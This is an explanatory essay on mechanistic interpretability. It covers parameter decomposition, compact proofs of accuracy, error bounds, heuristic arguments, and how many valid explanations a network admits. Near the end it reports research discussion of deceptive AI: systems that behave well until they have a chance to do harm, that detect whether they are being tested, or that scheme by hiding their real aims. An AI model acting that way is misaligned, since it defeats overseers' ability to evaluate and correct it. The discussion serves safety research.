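Each piece *u_c v_c*ᵀ measures the activations along one direction, *v_c*, and writes the result along another, *u_c*. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so using all the pieces together with Δ leaves the network unchanged. The difficult part is deciding which pieces the network needs for a particular input.

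A second network estimates each piece's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. It is trained to rate as few pieces as important as possible, while making sure the others can be removed, completely or partly and in any combination, without much effect. Testing different combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same quantity, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together would treat both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the result by 5.

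The finished decomposition had almost 10,000 active pieces, and an average of 205 were important for each token. The researchers tested it by changing all four layers at once and measuring the loss on new text. All the simplified versions leave out Δ:

| Version of the network | Loss | Training computation needed for the same loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
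| Less important pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces rated above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces together almost reproduce the original network, so nearly all the damage comes from leaving some of them out. The results are roughly as good as the 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced only one layer, but the networks are too different for a close comparison. For a closer comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLP blocks of their own model with transcoders. With each method's standard training, parameter decomposition raised the loss less for a given number of active parts. This clear advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched, although parameter decomposition was more robust to being tested differently from how it was trained.

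A four-layer model gives errors few opportunities to grow, so these figures may not carry over to models with dozens of layers.

Reducing the less important pieces by random amounts raised the loss by only 0.13. That test missed much more harmful combinations of reductions, which Bushnaq and colleagues found by searching for the worst one. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 80 steps it was 3.8, and after 320 it was 40. Setting every weight matrix to zero gave 67. The researchers don't think that a good decomposition should withstand every such search, because with thousands of pieces to adjust, a search might combine what is left of them into a computation that the original network never performs.

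## Proving a worst-case limit on the accumulated error

A search for harmful combinations of errors, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues ran, can't show that nothing worse exists. A mathematical proof can set a limit that the damage never exceeds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned explanations of small networks into such proofs. The explanations were accurate and left only small errors, but many of the limits the researchers could prove were too loose to be useful.

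### Turning an explanation into a proof

Each proof shows that a network gives the right answer on at least a fraction *b* of all possible inputs. The simplest method is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This brute-force method gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it is impractical for a language model, which has too many possible inputs. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. An explanation of the network allows a proof between these extremes, because it shows which inputs the network treats alike, so one calculation can cover a whole group of them.

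A compact proof consists of a program that calculates a number *b* from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. A good explanation should give a short proof with *b* close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for judging explanations of networks, points out that researchers can apply this test to explanations found by any method, and that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

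A compact proof is also a harsher test than replacing a network's activations with a reconstruction, because it must hold even if the omitted parts take the most harmful values.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained 151 of them, each from different random starting weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check every one. The networks, which have a single attention head and no MLP blocks, averaged 99.92% accuracy.

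The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into its output. If the input is 10, 20, 49 and 50, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number also has a small effect on the output through a direct path that bypasses the attention head.

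### Shorter proofs with looser bounds

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use the explanation to different degrees. The longest, apart from brute force, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the smaller numbers are all 20s, and right whenever they are all 49s, it will also be right when they are a mixture of the two. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which cuts the number of cases from about 64⁴ to about 64³. The other 100 strategies cut it to about 64². Some of them treat all the numbers well below the largest as a group, and assume that the network attends to the most harmful one.

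The table shows the average results for the 151 networks, with each row adding a further shortcut:

| Method of proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Approximate the attention scores by one simple pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
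| Bound the remaining attention scores without multiplying any matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Do the same for the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of proven accuracy. The later proofs lose much more. One variant, which uses a cruder limit on the direct path, proves an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

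Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds when the explanation was better, meaning that the network's attention scores fit the simple pattern more closely. For one strategy, the closeness of the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

### Small remainders with a large product

The largest drop in the table, from 67.5% to 31.6%, comes from errors that compound. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The network stores this matrix as a product of four smaller ones. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the scores almost all follow one pattern, rising steadily with the number in the column. The strength of this pattern, measured by how much it can stretch a list of numbers, is about 7,440, compared with just under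 15 for the next strongest.

The researchers split each of the four matrices into a structured part and a remainder so that they could use this fact without multiplying the full matrices. They could calculate everything involving a structured part exactly and with little computation. That left the product of the four remainders, which looked like random noise.

Attention depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, so the proof needs a limit on the largest such difference in this product. Multiplying the four remainders together gives the exact answer, just under 1.85. That is small, about a quarter of the average difference between the scores of neighbouring numbers, which is about 6.9. But the proof was meant to avoid the full multiplication.

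A method that needs less computation uses the gain of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of numbers. Applying the matrix to a list with 1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere gives the difference between two entries in each row. That list has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the gain. The gain of the product is just under 7.6, which gives a limit of 10.7. The gains of the separate remainders are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30 and give a limit of about 43. The product's gain is much smaller than 30 because the remainders do not all stretch the same directions most.

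Another method adds up the largest differences in each row of a matrix. For example, take the product

(1, −1) × [3, 1; 2.9, 1.1] = (0.1, −0.1),

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the second matrix. The entries of the result differ by 0.2. But the rows of the second matrix have differences of 2 and 1.8, and a method that ignores the signs in (1, −1) adds them to get 3.8. This is a valid limit, but it is nineteen times too large because it misses the cancellation.

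If the researchers first multiplied the four remainders into two matrices and then used this method, the limit was 7.94, or 5.67 if they removed more of the structure beforehand. If they applied it repeatedly and multiplied nothing, the limit rose to 97. Another quick calculation, based on the sum of the squares of each remainder's entries, gave 2,732. In the table below, *v* is the number of different tokens and *d* is the width of the network:

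| Method | Cost grows with | Limit | Steps between neighbouring numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply all four remainders | *v*²*d* | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply into two, then add row differences | *vd*² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Gain of the product | *vd*² | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Gains of the four remainders, multiplied | *vd*² | 43 | 6 |
| Add row differences repeatedly | *vd* | 97 | 14 |
| Sums of squares, multiplied | *vd* | 2,732 | 400 |

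With a limit of 97, the proof can't rule out that the network puts as much attention on 37 as on 50. For this network, replacing the method that gives a limit of 5.67 with the one that gives 97 lowered the proven accuracy from 64% to 29%. Both proofs used a method that takes little compute for the direct path.

The savings hardly matter for such a small network, but they would for a language model. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, *v*²*d* is 2.5 trillion, while *vd* is 50 million.

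Ignoring the signs of the terms being added roughly explains the factor of 52 between 1.85 and 97. The networks have a width of 32, so each entry in a product of two remainders is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are about equal in size and have random signs, their sum is typically √32, or 5.7, times the size of one term. A method that ignores the signs has to allow for all 32 terms having the same sign, which makes the sum 5.7 times larger again. Multiplying four matrices involves three such sums, so the limit could be too large by a factor of up to about 5.7³, or 180. With a width of 1,000, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 32,000. Worst-case limits of this kind therefore become looser as networks get wider, even when the real errors cancel just as well.

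Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. Structure makes a short proof possible because one can describe a pattern once and use it many times, but noise has no pattern to describe. They speculate that many networks have no short, human-understandable reason why errors don't compound from layer to layer. If so, the only way to prove that the errors cancel may be to do the whole calculation.

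### Replacing the remainders with random noise

The natural reply is that a worst-case limit allows for errors that reinforce one another, while nothing makes most of the errors in a real network do so.

Gross and colleagues tested this by replacing the entries of the four remainders with random values from the same distribution. Over 100 repetitions, the largest difference in a row of the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Treating the remainders as noise therefore gives an estimate about 30% below the true value of 1.85, whereas the usable limit that takes the least computation is 52 times too high.

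But 1.85 is about four standard deviations above the random average, which would almost never happen by chance, so the remainders contained some structure. The errors were larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest that training caused this. When the largest number in an input is high, the next largest is likely to be further below it, so the network's scores can be less precise. This bias was harmless here, but an estimate that treats the remainders as noise would also miss a harmful bias.

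### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that funded Gross's project, has been trying to make such estimates systematic. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied what they call heuristic arguments, which presume that quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, one estimates the average of *XY* as the average of *X* times the average of *Y*, then raises the estimate if someone shows that *X* and *Y* tend to be large together. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument is always open to revision when someone discovers something new.

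Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, about 6,200 pairs of primes below a million would differ by 2. They are not independent, because if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

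In the attention example, the presumption of independence would give an estimate of about 1.3, and noticing that the errors are larger for larger numbers would be a reason to raise it. Deciding which reasons count is difficult, because someone could choose only the correlations that push an estimate in the direction they want. The main problem Christiano and colleagues leave open is whether any general procedure can accept good arguments of this kind and reject spurious ones.

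A later result from the same organisation shows that the approach can work well in a favourable case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. The simplest versions track the average of each activation and how pairs of activations vary together. Versions that use more computation also track relationships among three or four activations. Every version leaves out more complicated relationships, on the assumption that they don't matter.

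They tested the method on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and a width of 256. It was more accurate than running the network on random samples with the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew when they estimated the probabilities of rarer events. This is promising for cases like the factory's fault light.

The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

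(*L*/*n*)*ᴷ*,

where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width and *K* is the size of the largest groups of activations that the method tracks. If *K* is 3, doubling the depth makes this limit eight times larger, and doubling the width makes it eight times smaller. The error would therefore grow with depth far more slowly than the exponential growth that a gain above 1 allows. Greater width would help, whereas it makes the worst-case limits looser.

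However, the presumption of independence is especially safe in these networks because their weights are independent. Training creates relationships between weights, as in the earlier example of weights that match an omitted pattern. The theoretical results are also averages over random networks, so they don't guarantee accuracy for any particular one. And the method estimates an average over all inputs, so it doesn't predict the network's output for a particular input.

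### Proofs from crosscoders

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct a proof automatically from a sparse crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. The proof needs a limit on the difference between the network's final activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them.

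The outline works forward one layer at a time. It uses the earlier formula for errors that grow with depth, but with a separate gain and new error for each layer. To calculate a layer's new error, one runs the layer on the crosscoder's reconstruction of its input and compares the result with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the layer's output.

Some of the new error comes from interactions between features. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. After ReLU, the neuron outputs 1. A proof that includes only the stronger feature gives an output of 3, which is too high by 2. The number of possible feature combinations grows exponentially, so handling one feature at a time keeps the proof short, but each additional feature then adds to the error.

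The study used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution, measured in absolute value. The limits for a single MLP layer were informative, but those for the whole network would be too loose to establish anything about its performance. The proof outline also does not fully cover the attention blocks or the steps that rescale activations.

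Penalising the interactions while training the crosscoder reduced them and raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature for each neuron and token in one layer, an ordinary crosscoder kept 10% of the performance it had with all its features, and one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%. An explanation can therefore be made easier to use in a proof without changing the network.

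### Distinguishing a loose limit from a large error

A loose bound mostly reflects the proof and is only weak evidence about the network. The networks that found the largest number were 99.92% accurate on average, whichever proof the researchers used. A proven accuracy of 28% means that the explanation, with the calculations that the proof allows, guarantees the right answer on 28% of inputs. It leaves the other 72% undecided, though brute force shows that the networks got almost all of those right. If a network were too large for brute force, nobody would know how many of the undecided inputs it got right.

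The reverse inference is safer. If a short proof gives a tight bound, the explanation must include nearly everything that matters for the network's accuracy, since even the worst possible values for the details it leaves out would barely change that accuracy.

Finding out whether an error is really large requires a lower limit as well as an upper one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated both for the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of GPT-2. They took a sentence and, at each layer, defined a region containing the activations it would produce if its words were replaced with synonyms. They used a verification program to prove an upper limit on the explanation's error anywhere in the region. They then searched the region for the largest actual error they could find, which gave a lower limit on the true maximum.

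Both figures rose in later layers, so the explanations did get worse there, and the verification program wasn't just becoming less precise. But activations in GPT-2 also tend to be larger in later layers, which may account for some of the increase.

Ladner and Althoff reduced the proven limit for the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 by about 90% by training it with worst-case errors in mind. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when words were replaced with synonyms. A more faithful explanation of a fragile network will also be fragile, and they attribute their result partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

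These limits don't measure how errors accumulate, because each applies to a single layer and the region of possible activations is defined separately for each one. They could be combined into a proof about the whole network only if each layer's region contained everything the previous layer could produce. The region used at layer 6 was about five times too small.

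## How accurate an explanation must be for which prediction

A tight limit on an explanation's error is only useful to someone who knows how much error they can accept. Dmitry Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher, argues that one can only interpret a network at a particular scale of precision.

A very coarse explanation of a large language model is a table of which words tend to follow which. Building the table requires no training, only counting sequences of up to three or four tokens, and it achieves most of the reduction in loss from an untrained model to a state-of-the-art one. But its loss is worse than that of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and it leaves out nearly everything that makes the large model capable.

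The most detailed explanation of a network would have to cover every accident of its training. The network starts from random weights and learns from a limited sample of noisy text. If it uses ReLU, it can only approximate a smooth curve with straight segments. Researchers don't want an explanation of each resulting imperfection.

### Choosing a scale

Vaintrob thinks an explanation that covers everything that helps the network predict new text would still include too much. Suppose a few dozen fans have posted the same quotation from an obscure story. A network that memorises it will predict both its training text and some new text slightly better. Such an explanation would need an entry for this quotation and for thousands like it, when it would be enough to know that the network stores many such quotations.

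Vaintrob proposes measuring precision by loss and using a stronger model to choose the scale. If a model's loss is 2.3 and a much better model's is 2.0, the gap of 0.3 is a natural scale for the first model. A researcher would then degrade the first model until its loss rises by about 0.3 and check whether a finding about the original still holds. Findings that still hold probably concern general abilities, and those that don't probably concern something closer to memorisation.

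To make the worse version, he suggests a sampling method that combines small steps that reduce the loss with random changes to the weights, while staying near the original weights. In the idealised case, it visits each kind of solution with a frequency proportional to

*V e*^(−*L*/*T*),

where *V* is the volume of weight settings that produce that solution, *L* is its loss, and *T*, the temperature, sets the strength of the random changes. Suppose memorising the quotation lowers the loss by 0.001, but only one in a million of the nearby weight settings does it. At a temperature of 0.0001, the sampled network knows the quotation about 2% of the time. At half that temperature, it knows it over 99% of the time. An ability that requires equally precise weights but lowers the loss by 0.1 survives at both temperatures.

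This lets researchers choose how precise an explanation must be, but Vaintrob acknowledges that loss may be the wrong thing to measure. Some networks can lower their loss just by becoming more confident in their predictions. Loss is also an average, so the method has the same problem with rare events as in the example of the factory's fault light. An ability to recognise one unusual kind of dangerous request might lower the average loss less than the quotation does, in which case the sampler would discard that ability first.

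### How leaky is too leaky

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that large networks have no good abstractions above the level of directions in activation space and simple functions of those directions, and that any higher-level description would be extremely leaky. He also expects it to be very hard to understand a network by building up from the directions. Similarly, no one could use a short description of every transistor in a computer to predict what its programs do without bringing in other concepts.

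Jeremy Gillen replied that we have abstractions for people, animals, companies and markets that help us predict their behaviour and sometimes change it. Greenblatt answered that he had meant a description that accurately predicts *all* of a system's behaviour, and that he doubted one existed for people or markets either. He agreed that less complete abstractions exist.

Gillen responded that accuracy is a matter of degree. Even a description in terms of directions leaves out rounding errors, and a version a person could follow would leave out much more. He would gladly give up some accuracy for better predictions about situations nobody has observed, especially which of them might be dangerous. For example, someone who knows that a colleague is afraid of dogs can't predict her next sentence, but can predict that she will cross the road to avoid a dog in a city neither of them has visited.

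Greenblatt and Gillen disagreed much less than they had seemed to once they had clarified what they wanted to predict. But the colleague's fear is a useful variable partly because people have seen others frightened in many situations. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system, so any high-level variables it might have would need testing before anyone relied on them in unfamiliar conditions.

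### When there is no shortcut

Some systems may be impossible to predict in detail without running them. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without tracking it day by day. A system is computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as simulating every step. Irreducibility differs from chaos because it can prevent shortcuts even when the starting state is known exactly.

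In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter Park argued in late 2022 that advanced AI systems will probably be irreducible when they interact with a complex environment. The most efficient way to predict their behaviour would then be to run them in that exact environment, and studying their circuits would help little. He compared this with ecology, where researchers can often explain an outcome afterwards but could not have predicted it. He also cited as a warning the Human Brain Project, which spent heavily on simulating a brain from its neurons upwards and, in his view, failed because of irreducibility.

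Park accepted that coarse models can make reliable predictions, but thought these would be narrow. One of biology's best examples is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male offspring as female. Few other traits have an explanation that gives such a precise number.

Erik Jenner, who co-wrote the 2023 review of natural abstractions, agreed that nobody could predict an advanced system's every action without running it, but he thought some important coarse facts might be easy to extract. For example, anyone who roughly understands AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, can predict that it will win, even though they can't predict its moves without running it. Similarly, a researcher might find that part of a network checks whether the network is still being tested, and that changing the result of this check dramatically changes the network's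 behaviour. Jenner called this second example unrealistically optimistic, but said that nothing in Park's argument ruled it out.

Park replied that researchers would need luck to find such facts quickly, and that safe experiments would be more efficient. Jenner objected that experiments are a poor way to detect deception, because a deceptive system might behave well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. Other commenters questioned the comparison with brains, because researchers can read and change every number in a network. One also pointed out that irreducibility treats how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no question, when it is a matter of degree.

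### Coarse predictions of irreducible systems

Israeli and Goldenfeld had already studied the general question in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change colour at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns so complicated that Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of irreducibility, conjectured that there is no shortcut for predicting them.

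To build a coarse version of a rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and gave each block a single value. They then looked for a simpler rule that predicted the values of the blocks exactly. As in the El Niño example, the result must be the same whether one summarises before or after running the system. They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. A black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one neighbour is. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row, so every black run of three or more loses a cell at each end at every step. We can divide the row into blocks of three and call a block "solid" if all its cells are black. After three steps, a block is solid only if it and both neighbouring blocks were solid at the start.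 This coarse rule has a shortcut. To predict whether a block will be solid after 3,000 steps, one only has to check whether it and the 1,000 blocks on each side are solid now.

The coarse prediction remains exact even when small differences grow without limit. If every cell is white, the row stays white forever. Changing one cell to black starts a pattern that spreads one cell in each direction per step, so after 3,000 steps the two rows differ in cells 3,000 places from the original change. But neither row ever contains a solid block, so the coarse rule is right about both. The omitted detail grows but never affects the quantity to be predicted, so the fifth premise of the objection from small details is false.

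However, the easy question may not be interesting. If the cells start with random colours, a block has only a 1 in 512 chance of being solid after three steps, and the coarse rule does not describe the complicated pattern everywhere else. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, either. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules known to be irreducible when Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote. Its fully predictable coarse version is trivial, because it tracks a five-cell pattern that Rule 110 never produces and so always predicts that the pattern will be absent.

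In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that the chance of finding a coarse version approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. This is encouraging for abstractability, but their automata apply one simple rule everywhere, whereas a trained network has different weights in every layer. Even if a coarse description of the network exists, it may not include anything its users care about.

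### Few variables and many nines

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, December 2023) is a debate about the prospects of reverse-engineering networks from their small components upwards. A central issue was also how much of a network an explanation must cover. Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large model should account for about 99% of its performance. He roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics would do no better than GPT-4's weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5.

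As with the simplified networks described earlier, a small shortfall in loss can mean a large drop in ability. The missing 2% might include everything the new model can do that the old one couldn't, and those new abilities may be the ones that worry people.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on mechanistic interpretability, found this argument compelling but did not accept the 99% standard. He suspected that the differences relevant to safety lie in a few places where the stronger model succeeds and the weaker one fails, so researchers could focus on those. Greenblatt suggested a way to test an explanation on such differences. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that solves 40% must include something GPT-3.5 lacks. But Greenblatt expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as explaining 98% of the loss, because so many parts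 of the network contribute to programming.

Researchers had not come close to meeting either standard. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the network less likely to copy certain earlier words. A loose description of the head's role accounted for 77% of its effect on the loss, and a more specific description accounted for 30–40%.

Wentworth, commenting on the debate, wanted researchers to look instead for a small set of variables that determines an outcome almost completely. He argued that such sets exist in most sciences, and that once the variables are known, everything else is irrelevant. The variables "screen off" the rest, which is the same idea as mediation in a natural latent. Finding such a set in part of a network would be useful even before anyone understood how that part works, because it would rule out a huge number of other influences.

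But the screening has to be very precise. Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard, but said that "many nines" might be needed when many bits are involved. Small chances of error add up, as they do over a language model's successive choices. A model that is 99.99% accurate on each of 1,000 independent yes-or-no details gets them all right only about 90% of the time.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that interpretability researchers were already looking for small sets of variables, but that no small set reached 99%, even for a narrow piece of behaviour. Wentworth answered that they should keep investigating whatever remained unexplained until the explanation reached 99%. Shah said that, with existing methods, this meant adding so much of the network that the explanation was no longer small.

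They disagreed about the reason. Shah guessed that the networks themselves are messy, while Wentworth guessed that the methods are primitive. Later work partly supports each view. Better methods have produced smaller circuits for the same behaviour, but the unexplained remainder still mattered in the experiments described earlier. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability because he wasn't convinced that useful applications need 99%.

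### Explanations that fit too easily

An explanation can also score well with the wrong variables. In the same debate, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half works out what the user wants and passes on fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever shape those numbers describe. A sparse autoencoder applied to the second half might find a feature for giraffes and another for elephants, because each request mentions only one or two animals. Those features could reconstruct the activations well, but the second half has no variable for giraffes. Given the right fifty numbers, it would draw a unicorn even if none had appeared in training, which an explanation in terms of known animals would not predict.

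Another participant thought the example was unlike a language model, which can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. The autoencoder has to divide its dictionary among all those tasks. It may not have room to give every animal a feature, so it might have to learn size and tail length after all.

Testing a causal model by swapping representations, as in the France and Japan experiment, requires a mapping from the network's activations to the model's variables, and the choice of mapping creates a more general problem. Most researchers use linear mappings, which treat each variable as a direction or a small set of directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with every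 swap turning out as predicted.

The two most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations and looks up the value the algorithm would give the variable. After a swap, it chooses activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The match comes entirely from the mapping, so it provides no evidence about how the network does the task.

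Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They used unfinished sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find something and Kristi gives it to someone, which a language model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible mappings, the algorithm's predictions were right for essentially every swap, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to this only in fully trained models.

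The flexible mappings failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the fitting data. Testing on new inputs is therefore a useful safeguard, as is limiting the mapping's complexity. But some networks may store information in nonlinear ways that a linear mapping would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

Even a network that computes a simple function can have many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the possible circuits, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. There were an average of 536 consistent ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, giving more than 45,000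 explanations with no errors.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The team found 159 ways to match these algorithms to the network's neurons so that every swap had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. It is unclear how far this result from toy networks applies to language models, because nobody can list every circuit in a language model.

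Having several explanations may not be a problem if they all make the right predictions. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but always predict the same motions. But different explanations of a network may agree on every input tested so far and disagree on the next one.

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a simple system with two inputs that are always equal, where only the first affects the output. A causal model in which only the second input affects the output can still pass the formal test for a causal abstraction, but it fails once the inputs differ. One commenter suggested restricting the causal model to cases where the inputs are equal. The author replied that this would make the model's predictions correct without making it a good account of how the system works.

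### One causal model, four predictions

The same causal model can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a network flags a message as threatening when its score is above zero, and the score is

(*h* + *c*)/2 + *d* + *t*.

A researcher has found *h*, a reading of how hostile a message is, with values spread evenly from −5 to 5. She has missed *c*, a second copy of the reading that always equals *h* on ordinary text. The term *d* stands for small details that add or subtract 0.1 at random. The term *t* is zero except in one message in a million, where an odd phrase makes it −10. In her causal model, the network flags a message whenever *h* is above zero.

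| What she wants to predict | How the causal model does |
| --- | --- |
| The share of messages flagged | Almost exactly right, at 50% |
| Whether the network flags a particular message | Right 99% of the time |
| What happens if she replaces *h* with its value from another message | Right about 75% of the time |
| Whether a very hostile message could escape | Wrong |

The first prediction succeeds because the small details cause as many false alarms as missed threats. Average behaviour is usually the easiest to predict, since errors in opposite directions can cancel and rare ones barely change the average. Predicting it correctly is also weak evidence for an explanation, because a model that flagged half the messages at random would get the share of messages flagged right too.

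For a particular message, the small details matter only near the threshold. Here *h* is within 0.1 of zero in 2% of messages, and the details push the score to the wrong side in half of those. If the researcher already has the message, she can run the network, so she needs the causal model only to find out why the network gave its answer.

The third prediction often fails because changing *h* leaves *c* unchanged. If *h* is −3 and she replaces it with 2, the causal model predicts that the network will flag the message, but the score is about −0.5. The prediction fails only when the old and new readings have opposite signs and the old one is larger in size. Tests on ordinary messages could not reveal the missing copy, but the swaps do, and she can use the pattern of failures to work out where to look for it. An explanation meant for controlling a network therefore has to be tested with the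 kinds of changes its users plan to make.

The rare phrase is the hardest to deal with, because random testing will probably miss it, but someone who finds it can reuse it. Whether a network will *ever* do something is a yes-or-no question, like whether AlphaZero will win. But AlphaZero can play a few poor moves and still win most of its games, whereas a single exception makes the prediction "never" false.

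Greenblatt raised a similar concern about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims until it can act on them. Even if researchers could translate a whole network into a huge program whose variables they understood, and each variable had roughly the effect they expected, he thought unforeseen interactions between the variables might amount to scheming. If interpretability went well, he still did not expect it to make him more than ten times as confident that a system was not scheming.

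He thought it might be much easier to show that a system *is* scheming. For that, an explanation only has to lead researchers to an input on which the system would misbehave, which they can then test by running the network in a secure setting. The explanation can be wrong about most of the network, and can even lead to many harmless inputs, as long as one input causes misbehaviour.
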